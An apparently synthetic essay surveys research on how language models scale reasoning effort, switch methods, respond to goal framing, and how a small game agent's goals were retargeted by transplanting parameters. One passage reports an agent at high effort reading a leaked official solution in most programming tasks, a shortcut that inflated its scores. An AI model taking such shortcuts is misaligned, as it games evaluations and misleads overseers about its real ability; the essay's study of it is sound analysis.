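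A model can also adapt by changing its method. In *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), Hu, Roshan and Varma gave models a problem like using a record of past trials to work out which two of several switches control a lamp. One method is to check each pair of switches against the whole record. The other is to go through the record and cross out every pair that a trial rules out. The first is easy to keep track of. The second requires keeping a list that starts with 6 pairs for four switches and 120 for 16, but it can shorten that list quickly.

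As the number of candidate pairs grew, the models moved from checking pairs to ruling them out. They did so less, or hardly at all, when the rule required exactly one of the two switches to be on (or the opposite, both or neither). Under such rules, a trial rules out fewer pairs. Hu and colleagues argue that the models were balancing a method's benefit against the computation it required, although nobody had rewarded them for using less.

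The pattern fits this explanation, but the evidence is limited. Another language model classified the methods, and it agreed with human judges on 86% of test cases. Problem size left most of the variation in method unexplained. The models might also have learned from human writing that people cross out possibilities when there are many of them, and be reproducing this sensible habit without weighing the effort involved.

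### The returns to higher effort settings

Effort settings resemble an instruction to try harder. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested them in eight recent models. Some tests were single questions about mathematics or science. In others, the model worked as an *agent*, taking many steps, such as running commands and editing files, to finish a task.

Models often solved more tasks at higher settings, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower ones. On a set of 89 computer tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at its second-highest tested setting and 73 at the highest. It solved five tasks it had failed at the lower setting but failed eight it had solved. Each agent attempted each task only once per setting, and repeated runs suggested that chance could produce reversals at a similar rate. A higher setting therefore doesn't necessarily make a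 model worse at the tasks it newly fails, but a user who runs it once can't be sure that it will solve every task it solved at a lower setting.

The extra cost was much clearer. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Sun and colleagues conclude that the setting multiplies the amount of computation, whereas Hu and Wang thought it only sets an upper limit. Both may be right about the models they tested. Hu and Wang used two older models on short problems, which left little room for extra computation, while an agent can always take more steps.

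Switching reasoning off did not always save money. On easy tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna cost more than four times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and took an average of 21.5 steps instead of 5.4. Counting only chain-of-thought tokens would have missed the extra steps.

The effort setting also changed what GPT-5.6 Sol did. In one set of programming tasks, the files contained a record of the official solution. The agent read it in 16% of tasks at low effort and in 75% at the highest setting. With the record removed and internet access restricted, the agent solved 59% of tasks at the highest setting, down from 77%. In Shenhav and colleagues' terms, a change meant to raise the intensity of control also changed its identity, from solving the problem towards looking up the answer. Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort therefore came from an unintended shortcut.

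Since models could not reliably tell from a task's description how much effort it needed, Sun and colleagues suggest starting with the lowest effort setting and raising it only after the answer fails a check. This method solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, and cost less for most of the commercial models. The method needs a reliable check, which is easier to find for a computer program than for a legal opinion.

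More reasoning can also reduce the effect of irrelevant influences. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested how the presentation of options, such as a preselected default, affects models' choices. Higher effort made the strongest models less sensitive to presentation, but for GPT-5, low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort over 100 times as much.

### Changing the purpose in one sentence

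The effort settings change how much a model reasons while the user's stated goal stays the same. To test whether the goal itself matters, a researcher could keep the effort setting fixed and change the goal. For example, they could use Kahan and colleagues' table on gun control, keep every number the same and vary only a sentence before it that states the user's goal.

| What the sentence varies | Example | Another explanation for a difference |
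|---|---|---|
| Promised reward | A tip of $1 or $1,000 for a right answer | The model never receives the money, and the offer may just resemble text that comes before careful answers. |
| Stated stakes | The result will decide a new law, or is only for practice | Urgent wording may lead to longer answers, whatever is at stake. |
| Political identity | An instruction to answer as a liberal or a conservative | The model may be portraying a partisan's mistake. |
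| Preferred task | The table concerns a topic that the model chose earlier, or one that it turned down | The model may choose topics on which it is usually right. |

Under equal deployment, none of these should change accuracy. Value-scaled deployment predicts that rewards and stakes will affect accuracy unless the model is already doing its best. If an assigned identity made the model more accurate when the data favored that identity's side, that would look like content-dependent competence.

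Identity is the hardest of these to interpret, because a model that is role-playing may reason correctly and still give a wrong answer to stay in character. The chain of thought could help show whether this happened. If the model works out the proportions correctly and then gives the partisan answer anyway, it is playing a part. If it stops at the shortcut when that suits its assigned side, it has behaved as Kahan and colleagues think their numerate participants did. This would be evidence rather than proof, since the chain of thought may not faithfully record the model's reasoning, as Hu warned.

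Such experiments are cheap to run but need many answers. If a model is right about 80% of the time, a researcher needs roughly 6,300 answers with each sentence to have a good chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points. She should also test several versions of each sentence, and an irrelevant sentence of the same length for comparison, because a change in wording alone may affect the answers.

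It is less clear what it would mean for a model to value two goals equally. Its choices between tasks could measure this, like the anagram volunteer's choices between payments, but they might only reflect which option sounds more natural. The rewards in training are easier to measure, and a developer can make them depend on anything. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 4 on anagrams labelled "for the animal shelter" and 1 on unlabelled ones, and each token subtracts 0.0001. If accuracy follows the curve used earlier, the best length is 2,996 tokens for the shelter anagrams, with 97.5% accuracy, and 1,609 tokens for the others, with 90% accuracy.

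The model would then do better on the same anagrams when they were for the shelter, even though the user offered it nothing. The developer would know that training had rewarded the model more for tasks with that label, much as Bustamante and colleagues' participants had earned more for certain colours, but someone who saw only the results might conclude that the model cared about animals. To learn from such a model whether a goal's content matters in its own right, one would have to know how training had rewarded each kind of task, and users of commercial models usually don't.

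### Redirecting a small agent

Wentworth's proposal to retarget a model's search suggests a more direct experiment, in which researchers replace the goal inside a trained system. *Searching for Goals* reports an attempt to do this with a small agent that plays Craftax, a simple game about gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. The agent is a neural network with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps.

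The researchers first looked for a representation of the current goal in the network's activity. They trained simple detectors to predict from this activity what the agent would try to do next, such as gather a material. These worked well, but so did detectors that used only what the agent could see, because the view and the agent's possessions often make the best next move obvious. Adding the supposed goal signals to the network's activity did not make the agent pursue other goals.

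A second method was more successful. The researchers trained copies of the agent further with a different reward, for example one given only for killing cows. They then found the parameters that had changed most and copied their new values into the original agent. Changing between 500 and 50,000 parameters, at most 1% of the total, was enough to make the original perform as well on the new goal as the retrained copy.

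The researchers think the transplant strengthened immediate responses, so that an agent with the cow parameters is more likely to attack when a cow is near, although the result looks like a goal slot. Each goal seemed to depend on its own set of parameters. The researchers found no common place to write in an arbitrary goal, and no sign of long-range planning that could be redirected to a new target. They compare the immediate responses to the shards of shard theory.

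The result shows that someone can retarget a system that has no general planner. Retargeting therefore isn't good evidence of general-purpose search unless the system also finds new ways to reach its new goal. A stricter test would reward an outcome that takes a long chain of unfamiliar steps to reach, and check whether the altered agent works out those steps.

The agent may lack a planner because it is small, or because quick reactions are enough to do well in this game. It may also have a planner that the researchers didn't find, and they call their evidence on goals inconclusive. They mention another game-playing agent in which others found long-range planning, but its game offered no practical way to give it a different goal. They suggest that agents built on language models might be easier to redirect, since such models are trained on text about almost every goal a person could want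 them to pursue.
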